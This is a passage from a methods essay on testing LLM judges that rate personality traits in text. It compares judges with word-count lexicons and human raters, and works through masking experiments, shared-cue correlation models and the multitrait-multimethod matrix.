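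A word-based predictor would be easy to add to this study. A predictor with weights from real people's writing could score all 290 stories, and researchers could then correlate its scores with the judges' scores and the participants' own answers. At 8,000 words per person, the typical sampling error for negative-emotion words is about 7% of their rate, compared with 54% for a 150-word reply. Researchers would need to match the traits carefully, since HEXACO agreeableness and emotionality don't correspond exactly to the Big Five versions.

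## Using word lists to find what a judge relies on

A lexicon can help check a judge model without producing a trait score. Researchers can use it to choose which words to show the judge, or to describe the texts that the judge rates highly. Both uses aim to identify the cues the judge relies on, whether or not those cues are valid. Word counts don't have to measure personality well for this purpose, so their weak correlations with questionnaire scores matter much less. Commercial models rarely give researchers access to their internals, so changing the input is often the only way to find out which cues they use.

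### Masking the words outside the lexicon

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, hid much of the subject matter of human-written texts from judge models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask a model to label the writer high or low on each Big Five trait from the full text.
2. Mark the words to keep. These are the function words, plus any word found in chosen emotion and thinking-style categories from Empath and the NRC lexicon. Punctuation and emoji also stay.
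3. Replace everything else, including numbers, with an underscore, and merge neighbouring underscores into one.
4. Ask the same model the same question about the masked text.
5. Compare both sets of labels with the writers' questionnaire results.

Here are two neighbouring sentences from an essay, before and after:

| Original | Masked |
|---|---|
| I'm living my life the way I want to. | I'm \_ my \_ the \_ I \_ to. |
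| as stress-free as possible and as happy as possible. | \_ stress-\_ as \_ and \_ happy as \_ . |

Masking keeps "happy" because it is an emotion word, but removes "living", "life" and "way". The masked text still contains more information than a word count, because the remaining words stay in order and a judge can tell "not happy" from "happy". But masking can also mislead a judge by changing "stress-free" to "stress-\_", which suggests strain when the writer was describing the lack of it.

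For step 5, Harbison and Goel used the correlation between the two sets of high/low labels, along with kappa. When half the writers are high on a trait, which is nearly true of the essays, the two are related by

$$\kappa = 2r\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where *q* is the share of writers the judge labels high. They are equal if the judge splits the writers in half, and kappa falls behind as the labels become more lopsided. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini on 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays.

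| Trait | *r*, full text | *r*, masked | Kappa, full text | Kappa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 | .158 | .124 | .145 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | .220 | .119 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | .187 | .144 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | .135 | .136 |
| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | .044 | .026 |

All of these links are weak. For conscientiousness, a kappa of .220 means the model labelled about 61% of writers correctly, and masking lowered this to about 56%. The neuroticism figures imply that it gave about 96% of writers the same label. For openness, the share of writers given the more common label fell from roughly 84% to 70% after masking, which explains how kappa could rise while the correlation fell slightly.

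The drop for conscientiousness is too large to be sampling error, which is about .02 for each correlation. The drop for extraversion is less certain. Harbison and Goel tested whether each correlation was significant, but not whether the changes were. Five models, each run with two prompts on a subset of 226 essays, gave similar results. The number of significant correlations fell from four to one for conscientiousness, but only from eight to seven for agreeableness.

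The second set of texts was 226 introductions, averaging 89 words, that students had posted to a course forum. The models' extraversion ratings correlated significantly with the students' own scores in seven of the ten combinations of model and prompt, but in only two after masking. The average correlation fell by about half, from .17 to .09, which is a smaller loss than the drop from seven to two implies. The masked results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are identical under both prompts for all five traits, so there may be only nine separate combinations. The forum's template asked about hobbies, which gave extraverts an obvious place to mention friends and sport.

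Single Facebook statuses contained almost nothing to mask. They averaged 17 words, of which ten remained, including about two from the emotion and thinking-style lists. Only four of 50 correlations were significant on the full text, and chance alone would produce two or three. Harbison and Goel report masked results only for GPT-4o, which had three of the four. None of the three was significant after masking, but the full-text correlations may themselves have been due to chance.

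### How much a surviving link proves

The essay results show that a judge can reach much of its weak accuracy from only the words a lexicon also counts. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation fell only from .17 with the full text to .13 with those words alone. But the judge may not rely on those words when it has the full text. It might use "party" when that word is there, and "happy" only when it isn't.

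The test also masked only about 30% of the essays' words. Masking a random 30% would be a useful control. If that lowered the correlation for conscientiousness just as much, the drop would reflect the loss of text in general rather than the loss of subject matter. Harbison and Goel did not include this control, and they acknowledge that masked text may be unlike anything in the models' training data.

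Masking can remove misleading words along with useful ones. Researchers who identify authors by their style have long used it for this purpose, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) masks content words in the training data to keep a model from learning topics. A survey, *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), reports that masking all common nouns in newspaper articles barely changed how often a model identified the author across topics (70.4% before, 69.1% after), but masking only the proper nouns raised it to 80.3%. Masking may also have removed misleading words in the personality task, since Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation for agreeableness on the smaller set of essays rose from .17 to .25 under the basic prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation could therefore have stayed at .15 because masking removed useful and misleading words whose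 effects cancelled out.

A steady correlation doesn't show that the judge gave the same answers. GPT-5.4-mini was right about agreeableness for roughly 57% of writers each time, but not necessarily the same writers. Its two sets of labels could agree on as few as 14% of the essays, though the real overlap is surely much higher. To find out what a judge relies on, researchers need to compare its two labels for each text, as well as comparing each set with the questionnaires.

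The essays and Facebook statuses come from well-known research collections, so the models may have been trained on them, possibly with the trait labels. Masking words makes an essay harder to recognise, so accuracy could drop because a model no longer recognises the essay, even if the masked words weren't evidence it relied on. An accuracy of 61% suggests that the models hadn't memorised much. Performance on extraversion also dropped for the student introductions, which were private, so memory can't explain every loss.

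### The reasons a judge gives

Researchers can also ask a judge for written reasons, which seem to show more directly what it relies on. Harbison and Goel had GPT-4o-mini explain its extraversion labels for the 226 student introductions under two prompts. One asked only for a justification, and the other told the model to use only writing style, word choice and language patterns. One annotator then sorted the explanations.

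The share of explanations that were purely linguistic rose from 50.0% to 67.7% under the second prompt. The share that mentioned topics or demographic details fell from 50.0% to 31.9%, so nearly a third still included evidence that the prompt had ruled out. The type of explanation had little to do with accuracy. Under the first prompt, the label was correct for 60% of the linguistic explanations and 62% of the purely topical or demographic ones. Sport or fitness appeared in 14 explanations where the label "extraverted" was correct and in 14 where it was wrong.

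The annotator also seems to have applied the categories loosely. One explanation coded as linguistic is at least partly about the post's topic, because it cites a focus on academic interests as well as a lack of outgoing language. There was only one annotator, so nobody knows how often another person would have disagreed.

A model may also change its explanations without changing how it reaches its labels. Word lists could help researchers test an explanation by masking the words it refers to. If a judge's explanation for labelling someone extraverted is that they play sport, a researcher can mask the words about sport and ask again several times. If the label stays the same every time, sport probably wasn't essential to it.

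### Removing the passages a judge selects

In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used the judge itself to select the passages to remove. They asked each of five models to describe how a trait appears in writing, then to tag the passages in a text that fit its description. They deleted those passages and had the model rate the remaining text. If the model bases its ratings on such passages, it should then rate nearly everyone low on the trait.

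On the same collection of essays, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 57% both before and after the removal. But its labels had changed a great deal:

| Trait | High scorers labelled correctly, before | After | Low scorers labelled correctly, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 89% | 46% | 20% | 75% |
| Conscientiousness | 71% | 15% | 49% | 93% |
| Extraversion | 67% | 30% | 50% | 82% |
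| Agreeableness | 75% | 50% | 41% | 65% |
| Neuroticism | 94% | 83% | 12% | 31% |

GPT-4o seems to have relied heavily on the tagged passages, since it recognised only 15% of the conscientious writers without them. Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude from all their results that models may assign scores without much regard for personality-relevant content, but that seems wrong for GPT-4o. Removing the passages barely changed its accuracy because they were poor evidence of what people said about themselves, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed this reliance. In the lens model's terms, the cues had high utilization and low validity.

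Some of the shift could come from having less text to rate, and the judges' labels are also unstable. When Bhandarkar and colleagues changed the order in which they listed the traits, the smaller open models changed about 40% of their labels on a sample of 100 essays. But instability alone wouldn't explain why GPT-4o shifted towards "low" on all five traits. Instability may explain why Mistral, a smaller model, labelled more writers as open after the passages it had tagged as signs of openness were removed.

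The judge's own selection of evidence can also be wrong. In an example from Bhandarkar and colleagues, a writer grieved over a father's pain. ChatGPT tagged the passage as evidence for "lack of empathy" but wrote in its justification that the writer was showing empathy. Harbison and Goel fixed their word lists in advance partly to avoid depending on the judge's account of what it relied on.

Bhandarkar and colleagues used LIWC to check the tagged passages on a second collection of texts, which had trait scores from 1 to 5. They found, for instance, more words for social behaviour and positive emotion in extraverts' passages. This support is weaker than it sounds, because they repeatedly drew one text for each score, correlated the five trait scores with each word category and kept only the significant results. If they applied their threshold of *p* < .01 to each draw, as their description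 suggests, a word category could pass only by ranking the five texts in the same order as their trait scores or in exactly the reverse order. The averages of the correlations they kept would then show which direction was more common, but little about the strength of the link.

### Regressing the ratings on word categories

Researchers can also use word categories to describe a judge's behaviour without changing the text. They fit one regression to questionnaire scores and the same regression to the judge's ratings, then compare the weights to see where the judge relies too heavily on a cue, as human observers do with swearing. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* recommends this kind of analysis as a first step towards understanding such judges. It also suggests looking for language features that predict a judge's errors, which could help explain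 biases related to gender and age.

The method needs many texts, because with LIWC2015's 73 categories and only 100 texts, chance alone would explain about 74% of the variance. A researcher with a small sample should choose a few categories in advance. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues trained predictors on embeddings of Reddit text and examined how the predictions correlate with linguistic and emotional markers. But those predictors learned from human trait scores, so the results don't describe a prompted judge.

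Even a very good fit can't prove that the judge uses the words. People who write "thanks" and "appreciate" may also tend to concede arguments. If the judge responded only to the concessions, grateful words would still get a positive weight.

### Changing the words but not the conduct

Rewriting can separate the two. In a dispute over a refund, a researcher could write a speaker who accepts a lower offer and one who refuses it, each in a warm version and a curt one. A judge might give these agreeableness ratings:

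| | Warm wording | Curt wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the lower offer | 5 | 4 |
| Refuses it | 3 | 2 |

Here, changing the wording changes the rating by one point, and changing the conduct changes it by two. If the judge instead gave both warm versions a 5 and both curt ones a 2, it would be responding only to tone, much as a list of positive words does. Some effect of wording is reasonable because politeness is part of agreeableness. Human readers should also rate the four versions, to show how large that effect should be and to confirm that the rewriting did not change the conduct.

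The opposite test keeps the words the same and changes their order. "I will pay, not you" and "You will pay, not I" contain the same words, so every lexicon scores them equally. A judge that rates the first speaker as more generous must be using something a word count can't capture.

The original and rewritten essays from Sourati and colleagues would suit a first attempt. For example, the link between neuroticism and anger words disappeared when the essays were rewritten, whichever model and prompt were used. But Sourati and colleagues scored the two versions with trained classifiers. Giving both versions to a prompted judge would show whether its ratings change with the vocabulary.

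### Tests on model-written text

Harbison and Goel used only human writing, as did Bhandarkar and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests for a judge that rates the Big Five in text written by a model, though a few studies come close.

*Artificial Impressions* (2025) estimated from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity how warm or competent the model found prompts it had written, then used LIWC to compare their wording. Prompts that gave an impression of low warmth had more question words and more causal words, such as "because". Those that seemed highly competent had more insight words, such as "know". The analysis covers two broad social judgements, not the Big Five, and compares one word category at a time.

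*The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) ran regressions on model-written text. The text tended to contain more anxiety words when the prompt gave a higher level of neuroticism, and more achievement words when it gave a higher level of conscientiousness. These results describe how the writing model responds to its prompt. Testing whether a judge relies on the same words would also require the judge's ratings.

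Wigler and colleagues stripped the biographical details from personality profiles that models had used to write life stories, then asked models to pick the right profile for each story from five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were each right about 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The stories therefore convey personality and not just biography, but because the researchers didn't alter the stories, the result doesn't show which words the models relied on.

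The quickest way to fill the gap would be to reuse the dialogues that Han and colleagues generated. Those dialogues already have a judge's ratings, the judge's written rationales and LIWC percentages, so a regression would need no new text, though it would be wise to resolve the oddities in the LIWC figures first. Masking would require running the judge once more.

Masked persona dialogues would need careful reading, because models repeat words from their prompts. The mask would probably leave "anxious", which is an emotion word, but remove "talkative". The judge could then seem to rely on emotional language for neuroticism and on subject matter for extraversion, only because the mask had left one copied adjective and removed the other.

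## When agreement with a judge counts as evidence

Suppose that Gemini and a word list both score several hundred of GPT-5.2's dialogues for extraversion, and the two sets of scores correlate .48. A researcher might report that an independent method has confirmed the judge. That claim relies on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The word-based score comes from a separate method.
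2. The score has some validity on this kind of text.
3. Its errors are not the judge's errors.
4. Therefore, agreement between the two supports the judge.

The value of agreement between a word counter and a language model judge as evidence depends much more on whether their errors are independent than on whether they are separate methods. Independent errors are harder to show than separate methods, which are easy to establish.

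### A separate method

The word-count dictionary and the language-model judge are only partly separate methods, which may weaken their agreement as evidence. Both work from the same words, and the judge has very probably learned from the research behind the dictionary. When Harbison and Goel left judges with little more than the words a lexicon counts, the judges kept much of their accuracy, which was already weak.

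But a check doesn't have to be completely independent to be useful. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call independence "a matter of degree". Agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, meaning that the same kind of measurement gives the same result again, while agreement between two very different methods is evidence of validity. Two judge models using one rubric are close to the reliability end of this continuum. A judge and a word list are closer to the validity end, and a judge's rating and an agent's conduct in a later game are closer still.

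### Some validity on this text

Large samples of human writing support the better word-based scores, but those scores can be invalid for text written by a model. Serapio-García and colleagues found, however, that one predictor still tracked the traits the model was prompted to show. Even a lexicon with a sensible name can fail badly.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, for example, Contreras (2026) had each of 25 models answer 20 everyday prompts five times. Three judge models rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Both groups rated tendencies of AI assistants rather than the Big Five, including verbosity and guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse). Contreras also counted words, disclaimers and typical refusal phrases.

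The refusal count correlated −.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, although it should have risen with them. Readers tended to rate models that used more refusal phrases as less guarded, so Contreras didn't interpret the count. Without the human ratings, it might have looked promising, because it correlated .39 with the models' own questionnaire answers about guardedness, though with only 25 models that figure could easily be due to chance. Those answers correlated −.14 with people's ratings, so two measures can agree with each other when neither agrees with readers.

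The number of words per answer did better, correlating .44 with people's ratings of verbosity. This premise is therefore sometimes true, but a researcher has to test it on a sample of the text in question.

### Separate errors

A word list and a judge might both overrate the extraversion of someone who writes a warm, thankful reply, and one shared mistake of this kind can account for most of their agreement. Their errors can be related in this way even though word lists also make some mistakes, such as ignoring negation, that a judge probably avoids.

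A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let *T* be the trait and *C* a surface cue, such as cheerful wording, that both methods respond to. The judge's score *J* and the lexicon's score *L* are

$$J = .4T + .6C + e_J \qquad\qquad L = .3T + .6C + e_L$$

*T* and *C* each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The remaining errors, $e_J$ and $e_L$, are unrelated to everything else and just large enough to give each score a variance of 1. The judge then correlates .40 with the trait and the lexicon .30. Their correlation with each other is

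$$r_{JL} = (.4 \times .3) + (.6 \times .6) = .12 + .36 = .48$$

Three quarters of the agreement comes from the cue. If the judge responded to the cue as it does now but not to the trait, the correlation would still be .36.

Cheerful wording can be evidence of extraversion, because cheerfulness is related to extraversion in people. *C* stands only for the part of the wording that is unrelated to the trait.

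A judge with a validity of .80 and a lexicon with a validity of .60 would also correlate at .48 if they shared nothing except the trait (.8 × .6 = .48). The correlation alone therefore can't distinguish two good instruments from two poor ones with the same bias. Scoring more texts won't help much. About 370 texts would be enough to tell .48 from .36, but the researcher would already have to know that the cue contributed .36.

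#### Why low agreement doesn't refute a judge

Now suppose we replace the cue shared by the two methods with separate random errors of the same size. The judge still correlates .40 with the trait and the lexicon .30, but their expected correlation with each other is only .12. The check is now much more informative, even though the correlation it produces is much lower.

A study needs about 540 texts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .12. With 100 texts, it would miss the correlation nearly four times out of five. The judge in this example is about as accurate as the best word-based predictors on Facebook, so a researcher would be wrong to reject it because of a non-significant correlation.

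These figures assume that the texts are independent. Taking 27 replies from each of 20 personas gives 540 texts, but much less information than 540 separate personas would.

### What extreme personas do to the correlation

Persona prompts often ask for extremes, which makes texts vary more than ordinary writing does. In the example with the shared cue, suppose that the standard deviation of *T* triples while the weights and errors stay the same. The trait now contributes .12 × 9, or 1.08, to the covariance, and the cue still contributes .36. The variances of the two scores rise to 2.28 and 1.72, so the correlation is

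$$r_{JL} = \frac{1.08 + .36}{\sqrt{2.28 \times 1.72}} \approx .73$$

Neither instrument has improved. Each responds to a given difference in the trait exactly as it did before, but the differences are larger.

A persona prompt could also exaggerate the cue instead of the trait. If the outgoing characters are no more sociable than before but far more gushing, the standard deviation of *C* might triple while that of *T* stays at 1:

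| Illustrative case | Judge and lexicon | Judge and trait | Lexicon and trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | .48 | .40 | .30 |
| No shared cue | .12 | .40 | .30 |
| Three times the spread in the trait | .73 | .79 | .69 |
| Three times the spread in the cue | .87 | .20 | .15 |

Agreement in the table is highest where both instruments are least valid. A correlation of .8 on persona dialogues could therefore mean either that the judge recognises strong extraversion very well or that the writing model has produced a caricature that both methods detect.

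Even the more favourable explanation applies only to extremes. A judge that can separate "extremely talkative" from "extremely silent" may still be poor at ranking ordinary assistant replies. Researchers can remove the spread created by the prompts by also calculating the correlation within each persona, for example among only the dialogues whose prompt asked for an outgoing character. This correlation will usually be lower and take more texts to estimate, but it is closer to what they need to know about ordinary replies.

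### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

One way to look for a shared cue is to score more than one trait. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and correlating every score with every other. They called the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix and listed four requirements:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well above zero. This is the convergent test.
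2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits scored by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits scored by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in much the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The last three requirements test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed them. In one of their examples, Mayo had compared peer ratings of 166 people's intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. Peer ratings correlated with the matching objective measure at .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort. But rated intelligence correlated just as highly, at .46, with objectively measured effort. The two peer ratings correlated .66 with each other, while the two objective measures correlated only .10. Peers seem to have formed a general impression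 of each person that influenced both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect.

#### A worked matrix

The shared-cue model can produce a matrix for extraversion and agreeableness. In this example, the two traits are uncorrelated, *C* is a general pleasantness that raises both scores in both methods, and the weights are the same as before.

| | Judge, extraversion | Judge, agreeableness | Lexicon, extraversion |
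|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, agreeableness | .36 | | |
| Lexicon, extraversion | **.48** | .36 | |
| Lexicon, agreeableness | .36 | **.48** | .36 |

The bold values compare the same trait across methods. They exceed the others by .12, which is exactly the trait's contribution in the model. A researcher who saw only the .48, and not the full matrix, would greatly overestimate how much of the agreement came from the trait.

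If the judge ignored both traits and responded only to pleasantness, all six correlations would be .36. With 100 texts, a correlation of .36 is highly significant, so the judge would pass the convergent test. But it would fail the discriminant test, because its extraversion scores would correlate as strongly with the lexicon's agreeableness scores as with the lexicon's extraversion scores. Word lists are especially vulnerable to this problem, as the *BIG5-CHAT* replies showed.

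Telling a correlation of .48 from one of .36 when both come from the same texts requires roughly 530 texts for an 80% chance of success. Because pleasantness lowers neuroticism scores, the researcher should first reverse that scale or compare the correlations' absolute values.

#### When traits really do go together

A discriminant test can fail even when the instruments are sound. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that the trait structure found in people fits models' questionnaire answers poorly. Something similar may be true of the text they write. If GPT-5.2 makes every outgoing character kind as well, extraversion and agreeableness will rise together in its dialogues, and an accurate judge will give correlated scores.

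Crossing the traits in the persona prompts helps separate these explanations. Half of the outgoing characters and half of the quiet ones should be kind, and the rest unkind. Jiang and colleagues' characters already cover every combination of high and low on the Big Five. Human readers should check that the unkind characters are in fact unkind, because models sometimes write agreeably even when prompted not to.

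#### Cues that pass the test

The matrix can expose an overrated cue only if the cue affects more than one trait. Suppose that both methods overrate talk of parties as a sign of extraversion and expressions of thanks as a sign of agreeableness, and that the two cues are unrelated. The same-trait correlations would still be .48, but the correlations between different traits would fall to zero. The matrix would look almost perfect, even though three quarters of the agreement on each trait came from both methods overrating the same cue.

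Words copied from a persona prompt have the same effect, since each adjective usually belongs to a single trait. Passing the discriminant test rules out general pleasantness as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the two methods' errors are separate.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, faced a similar limit. They gave language models personas based on famous people, fictional characters or chat logs. Each persona answered a questionnaire, chose between actions in 30 everyday situations and wrote open-ended answers, which a judge scored. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, scores for the same trait agreed across these measures more than scores for different traits did. This is evidence against a response style that shifts all trait scores together. But the same model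 produced all three kinds of answer for each persona, so, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't rule out a bias the model brings to all of them.

### A second judge model instead

The usual alternative to a word list is another language model. It's easy to add and probably more accurate, but several recent studies have found that language models make many of the same mistakes as each other.

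A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the panel contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used it for a panel of models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The other figures below come from the study by Hossain and colleagues.

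| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models come from different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but all three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which could cause some of this overlap without any shared bias, the average correlation among the leading models hardly changed.

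In Kohli's study, agreement among judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. The three most closely correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from .39 to .46.

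Language models also tend to make the same mistakes in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

None of these studies asked models to rate personality. The closest task is probably in Kim and colleagues' study, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy, the correlation was about .65 if they came from different companies and only .02 higher if they came from the same one.

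That .65 probably overstates the models' shared error. If a person rates a résumé too low, both models will appear to have rated it too high. If the human ratings' errors were as large as the models', this alone would produce a correlation of .50 between models with unrelated errors. The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is better supported, because it appeared in all three of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two of which had definite right answers.

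#### Is a word list more independent?

In the shared-cue example, everything in a score except the trait is error, including the response to the cue. The judge's and lexicon's errors then correlate

$$\frac{.36}{\sqrt{.84 \times .91}} \approx .41$$

This is almost the same as the .42 that Hossain and colleagues found between leading judges from different companies. If a cue of that strength affects both methods, a word list is no more independent than a second judge, and it is less accurate. No study seems to have measured the real figure for personality scores on model-written text, so it could be much lower or higher.

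A word list still has the clear advantage that researchers can change it. They can remove "thanks", "great" and the other positive words from both the lexicon and the text, then rescore to see how much of the agreement depended on those words. A second judge told to ignore cheerfulness may still be influenced by it.

If the only available check is a second language model, a small open-weight one may be a better choice than a rival company's best model, because its errors overlap much less with a leading judge's. But the small models that Hossain and colleagues tested chose the better response only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with a weak word list, it would take many texts to learn much from their agreement with the judge.

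### When people are a better check

Human raters are better than word-count tools or human-trained classifiers for judging what impression a text makes. They are also the most direct way to find a trait-specific caricature, as long as they don't share it. A few hundred texts can be enough, and the cost can be modest. Contreras paid raters $2.50 a session, so 151 sessions, yielding 906 ratings, would cost about $380 before fees.

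People's ratings can also help measure how much error the judge and word list share. If the two methods have nothing in common except what readers see in the text, their expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{expected}} = \frac{r_{JH} \times r_{LH}}{\text{reliability of } H}$$

where *H* is the readers' average rating. The division corrects for noise in the ratings, which lowers both correlations in the numerator. In the invented example, a panel of readers with a reliability of .36 who ignored the cue would correlate .24 with the judge and .18 with the lexicon. The expected agreement would be .24 × .18 / .36, or .12, so the remaining .36 of the observed .48 would come from the cue.

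The same calculation for three pairs of measures in Contreras's data gives mixed results:

| Measures compared | Trait | Observed correlation | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' ratings and number of words | Verbosity | .87 | .75 |
| Judges' ratings and number of disclaimers | Verbosity | .48 | .70 |
| Judges' ratings and models' questionnaire answers | Responsiveness | .53 | .23 |

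Contreras treats the .87 as a sign that judges pay too much attention to length, since people's ratings correlated only .44 with word count. But people's average verbosity ratings had a reliability of only .31. Corrected for that unreliability, their correlation with length would be about .79, so much of the apparent difference may be noise in the human ratings. The .48 for disclaimers is lower than expected, which also shows how imprecise the calculation is with 25 models.

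The result for responsiveness, a tendency to adapt and engage helpfully, is more worrying because the judges agreed with models' self-descriptions much more than people's ratings would predict. Contreras found that this gap remained after controlling for length and formatting. A shared idea among language models of what a helpful assistant is like may affect both the models' questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings. The evidence is only suggestive, because a single shared trait could still explain all three correlations.

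Human raters who use the judge's scale can also detect a uniform bias, which a word-based score can't do because it has no natural scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues used a concordance coefficient, which falls when two sets of scores have different averages or spreads. On personas from one collection of chats, the judge's scores correlated .67 with questionnaire answers, but the concordance was only .49. Two sets of scores can therefore agree well on ranking and still differ considerably in value.

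People aren't fully independent of a judge model either, since it may have learned their habits, such as giving too much weight to swearing. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. This estimate probably makes people look more independent than they are, because the human majority defined the right answer, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct.

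### When behaviour is a better check

A claim about how an agent will act needs a measure of its actions, such as the concessions that Han and colleagues' agents made in the refund dispute. Zhang and colleagues used scenario questions, a substitute that takes less work. They scored each possible action in advance, so they didn't need a judge. Averaged over six narrow traits, the personas' choices correlated between .69 and .80 with their questionnaire answers. For famous people and characters, the choices correlated .57 with trait scores based on votes by a website's members, so agreement within the model was higher than agreement with an outside source. Errors in the votes could explain part of the difference.

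Contreras also compared scenario choices with questionnaire answers and found almost no relation between them (an average correlation of −.07). This probably conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result because they compared personas, while Contreras compared models without personas. A detailed persona guides a model's answers in both formats, and it increases the spread in traits, which raises correlations, as described earlier. Choosing an action from a list is also different from taking it, so a game with real choices over several turns would be stronger evidence about an agent's disposition.

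### Four outcomes and what to do next

In the table below, the judge and the word list "agree" if their scores for the same trait have a correlation well above zero, with enough texts to estimate it reliably. They pass the discriminant test if that correlation is clearly higher than the correlations between different traits.

| Judge and word list | Discriminant test | What the result supports | Next test |
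|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Passed | Both respond to something specific to the trait. It could be the trait, a caricature of it or words copied from the prompt. | Delete the prompt's words and rescore. If the agreement survives, have people rate a sample and calculate the expected correlation. |
| Agree | Failed | Both may respond to general pleasantness, or the traits may go together in the model's writing. The agreement is weak evidence for the judge on this trait. | Cross the traits in the persona prompts. Then vary tone and conduct separately, and have people rate the versions. |
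| Disagree | Passed | The weak link is specific to the trait, so both scores may have some validity. The judge could still be good and the word list poor. | Pool more text for each persona, and compare each method with human ratings. |
| Disagree | Failed | The result says little about the judge unless the word list is known to work on this text. | Check for a reversed scale, then test the word list against human ratings. If it works, use people or behaviour to test the judge. |
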